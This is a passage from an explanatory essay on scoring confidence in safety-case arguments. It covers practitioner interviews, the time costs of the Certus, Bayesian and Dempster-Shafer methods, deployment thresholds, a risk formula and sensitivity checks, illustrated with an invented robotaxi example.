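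At least twelve of those thirteen critics had never used a numerical method on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The person who was positive had found that experts give more useful judgements when they start from a proposed figure and revise it. That may be easier for the experts, but it could also bias their answers towards the starting figure. An assessor could check for this by giving two groups different starting figures.

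Searching for defeaters (doubts about the argument) had a more concrete benefit. One participant's company had already produced safety cases for several releases of its product when it first searched for defeaters systematically. It found about 25 problems it had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. But participants said it was difficult to know when to stop looking.

Diemert and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and they say the results can't statistically represent all practitioners. The interviews are better evidence of what worries people than of how common each worry is. Interpreting the interviews also took judgement. The two analysts agreed on an average of 57% of the detailed labels for each passage before they discussed their work, and 97% afterwards. Discussion could also raise agreement among assessors on scores, so a repeatability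 test should record the scores before the assessors discuss them.

Bloomfield and Rushby hope that practitioners will be less sceptical of simple calculations that supplement a review and a logical check. Simpler formulas would help with the complaint that people can't follow the mathematics, but they wouldn't show whether the figures are right. Only tests like the three above could do that.

Graydon and Holloway argue that a number no more accurate than a verdict in words may be more dangerous, because readers tend to trust it more. This is their reply to the suggestion that people should use the best numerical method available because they have to decide whether to deploy the system anyway.

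### What scoring costs

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, more than named any other barrier. In earlier interviews for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), nine practitioners and safety experts rated the size of safety cases as the biggest of seven challenges, and uncertainty, trust and confidence as the fifth. A scoring method that tries to help with confidence by adding several inputs to every step therefore worsens the challenge they rated biggest.

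Some scoring methods make the safety argument much larger. Graydon and Holloway note that the questionnaire method of Nair and colleagues requires a supporting argument with at least 51 elements for each item of evidence. A case with 132 items would need more than 6,700 extra elements.

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* estimates the work three methods require by counting the decisions a user has to make. It models the argument as a regular tree, with its size based on six published cases. The tree closest to those cases has about 350 nodes, of which 132 are items of evidence.

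| Method | Typical decisions about argument steps | Typical decisions about evidence | Typical hours | Worst-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 258 | 132 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 348 | 132 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 471 | 264 | 26 | 1,716 |

Diemert and Weber calculated the hours by assuming that each decision about evidence takes 5 minutes, each decision about an argument step takes 30 seconds, and only one step in five needs full attention because software fills in sensible defaults for the rest. The one-in-five share comes partly from earlier analyses of Certus, in which 21% of steps needed a custom rule. They chose the two times by intuition and describe the hours as rough illustrations.

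With these inputs, judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long, mainly because the user makes two judgements about each item, a decision and a degree of confidence in it, and the model allows 5 minutes for each. If someone who had just read a test report could make both in 5 minutes, its total would drop from 26 hours to about 15. If reading and judging each report took half an hour, Certus would need about 68 hours and the Bayesian network about 69, so the choice of method would hardly affect the time needed.

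The worst case for Certus assumes the user writes a separate rule for every combination of nine belief levels. One step with three sub-claims would need 9³ = 729 rules. The language has ready-made rules to avoid this, so the worst case shows what careless use could require. The paper puts this worst case at 270 hours, but its stated inputs give about 94 hours.

Defaults save time only if someone has checked them. The hypothetical software for the Bayesian method sets leakage to 1 by default. Under the paper's definition of leakage, a claim that needs all its sub-claims to be true would then always come out false, however good the evidence. Diemert and Weber also have an interest in the comparison, because they developed Certus and Diemert works for a company whose commercial tool includes a prototype of it.

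Even so, 13 hours is short compared with a thorough review, such as the external review of DeepMind's scheming case, which took roughly 78 working days. Scoring adds little work once a company has had a review like that, but without one, the scores will be quick to produce because nobody has looked closely at the evidence.

### A score needs a threshold

Diemert and colleagues describe the difficulty of interpreting a result of 0.82. It might be enough to deploy the system, or the company might need to do more work to reach 0.87. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the techniques they reviewed include a rule for using the result in a decision. Without such a rule, 80% confidence could be far too little, just enough or more than enough. The usual idea, as Nešić and colleagues describe it, is to treat a claim as true once the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand.

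Diemert recommends in his dissertation that the company set its deployment criteria before anyone scores the evidence. Otherwise, analysts may be pressured to choose a threshold just below the result. But the company can't set the criteria too early, because people need to see some of the argument to understand what meeting them would involve. He gives no universal minimum, since the right level depends on the risk and how much of it the company will tolerate. He also advises against demanding certainty, because that would discourage experts from admitting doubts.

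The threshold is worth checking, because the rules for combining scores can make it unreachable. In Diemert's example, the top claim is that an adaptive cruise control system does not make a car less safe while the system is switched off, and belief in this claim must be at least "very high". One branch states that the system can affect the car only through the brakes and engine torque. After someone raises the doubt that it might also affect other electronics, the new rule for this branch allows belief no higher than "uncertain", even if the doubt proves groundless. The rule for the top claim then keeps belief in that claim at or below "uncertain" too, so no evidence could meet the criterion unless the team changed the rules. The example is only an illustration, but such a conflict could easily go unnoticed in a case with hundreds of claims.

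A company whose system is already running also needs a threshold for acting. Diemert's method has separate criteria for continued operation, which the company sets when it deploys the system and checks whenever a performance indicator changes. If belief falls too low, the company has to decide how to respond, perhaps by revising the safety case. For the robotaxis, it could decide in advance how low confidence must fall before it takes the cars off the road.

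### Putting the doubt into the risk

One way to choose a threshold is to work out how much risk the remaining doubt adds. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_bad

P is the probability that the safety argument is correct. R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_bad is the estimated risk without the argument's support. R is the overall risk.

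Suppose the robotaxi company argues that its brake controller fails only once in a million times that a car needs it, so R_ok is 10⁻⁶. The assessor is 99% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the assessor would expect one failure in a thousand, so R_bad is 10⁻³. All these values are invented. The overall risk is:

R = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is eleven times the risk the company claims, and 91% of it comes from the 1% doubt. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

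| Change | Overall risk R |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Make the controller ten times better if the argument is correct (R_ok = 10⁻⁷) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cut the doubt to a tenth (P = 0.999) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add a backup that limits the risk if the argument is wrong (R_bad = 10⁻⁴) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Improving the controller barely helps. Adding a backup helps as much as removing nine-tenths of the doubt, and may be much easier. If the company has a limit L on the overall risk, the formula also gives the confidence it needs:

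P ≥ (R_bad − L) / (R_bad − R_ok)

For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶, P must be at least 0.999. Unlike a round number such as 0.95, this threshold has a reason that others can check.

The hardest input to estimate is R_bad, because it is the risk in a situation that the safety case is meant to rule out. If R_bad were one in a hundred, the overall risk would be about one in ten thousand. The formula also treats the argument as either right or wrong, although an argument could be slightly wrong with little effect on safety.

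P has to be the probability that the argument is correct, so it can't be an average of the scores for claims that must all be true. It also has to be fairly precise. Moving from "confident" (0.9) to "very confident" (0.99) on Bloomfield and Rushby's verbal scale changes the overall risk in this example by a factor of about nine. The students in Cyra and Górski's experiment used a different scale, but their ratings often changed by a whole grade when they repeated them.

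### Testing the decision

Because the inputs are so uncertain, an assessor should check whether plausible changes to them would reverse the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such "what-if" tests for Bayesian networks, and say the relationships the tests reveal matter more than the exact values.

Suppose the robotaxi company needs a confidence of 0.5 in its top claim, which would be far too low for a real fleet. Multiplying the three branch scores by the 0.9 for a complete hazard list, which assumes independence, gives 0.55 as before. Lowering any one of these four inputs by 0.05 leaves the result at about 0.52, so the case still passes. But tests that change one input at a time can't reveal the effect of an error shared by all four. If one assessor supplied them all and set each 0.05 too high, the corrected result is 0.43 and the case fails.

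Sometimes the sensitivity test shows that more precision isn't worth the effort. If we don't assume that the branches are independent, the same inputs give a range of about 0.50 to 0.72. However the branches depend on one another, the case would pass a threshold of 0.4 and fail a threshold of 0.8. Estimating the dependence would be worthwhile only if the threshold fell within the range.

### Minimums for each branch

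Diemert allows deployment criteria to set conditions on belief in any claim in the argument, not only the top one, so the company could also require at least 0.85 for each branch. The robotaxi case would then fail, despite meeting the overall threshold, because remote operations has only 0.8. The branch requirement stops a strong branch from offsetting a weak one, even if the overall score is an average.

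A minimum score for each branch can't replace the overall threshold, because small doubts in many branches add up. The minimums should reflect what is at stake, so the brake controller should have a higher one than the passenger display, although Bloomfield and Rushby require sound logic for both.

A failed minimum should send people back to the evidence. For them to know where to look, the published result has to include more than the total. For the robotaxis, it could read:

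"Confidence in the top claim is 0.55 assuming the branches are independent, and between 0.50 and 0.72 without that assumption. The required level, set before scoring, was 0.5. Remote operations scored 0.8, below its minimum of 0.85. Confidence that the hazard list is complete is 0.9. If every input were 0.05 lower, confidence in the top claim would be 0.43."

This takes five sentences, and it suits the way practitioners already use such results. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed, 14 had used confidence assessments to communicate with managers and others with a stake in the system, while only six had used them to support a decision to deploy. A manager who reads "0.55" learns only that the case passed. With the longer version, the manager can see that remote operations must improve before launch and can ask by how much. Raising the remote operations score to 0.95 would bring the total to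 about 0.65. To raise the total much further, the company would also have to improve its search for hazards and its evidence on vehicle faults.
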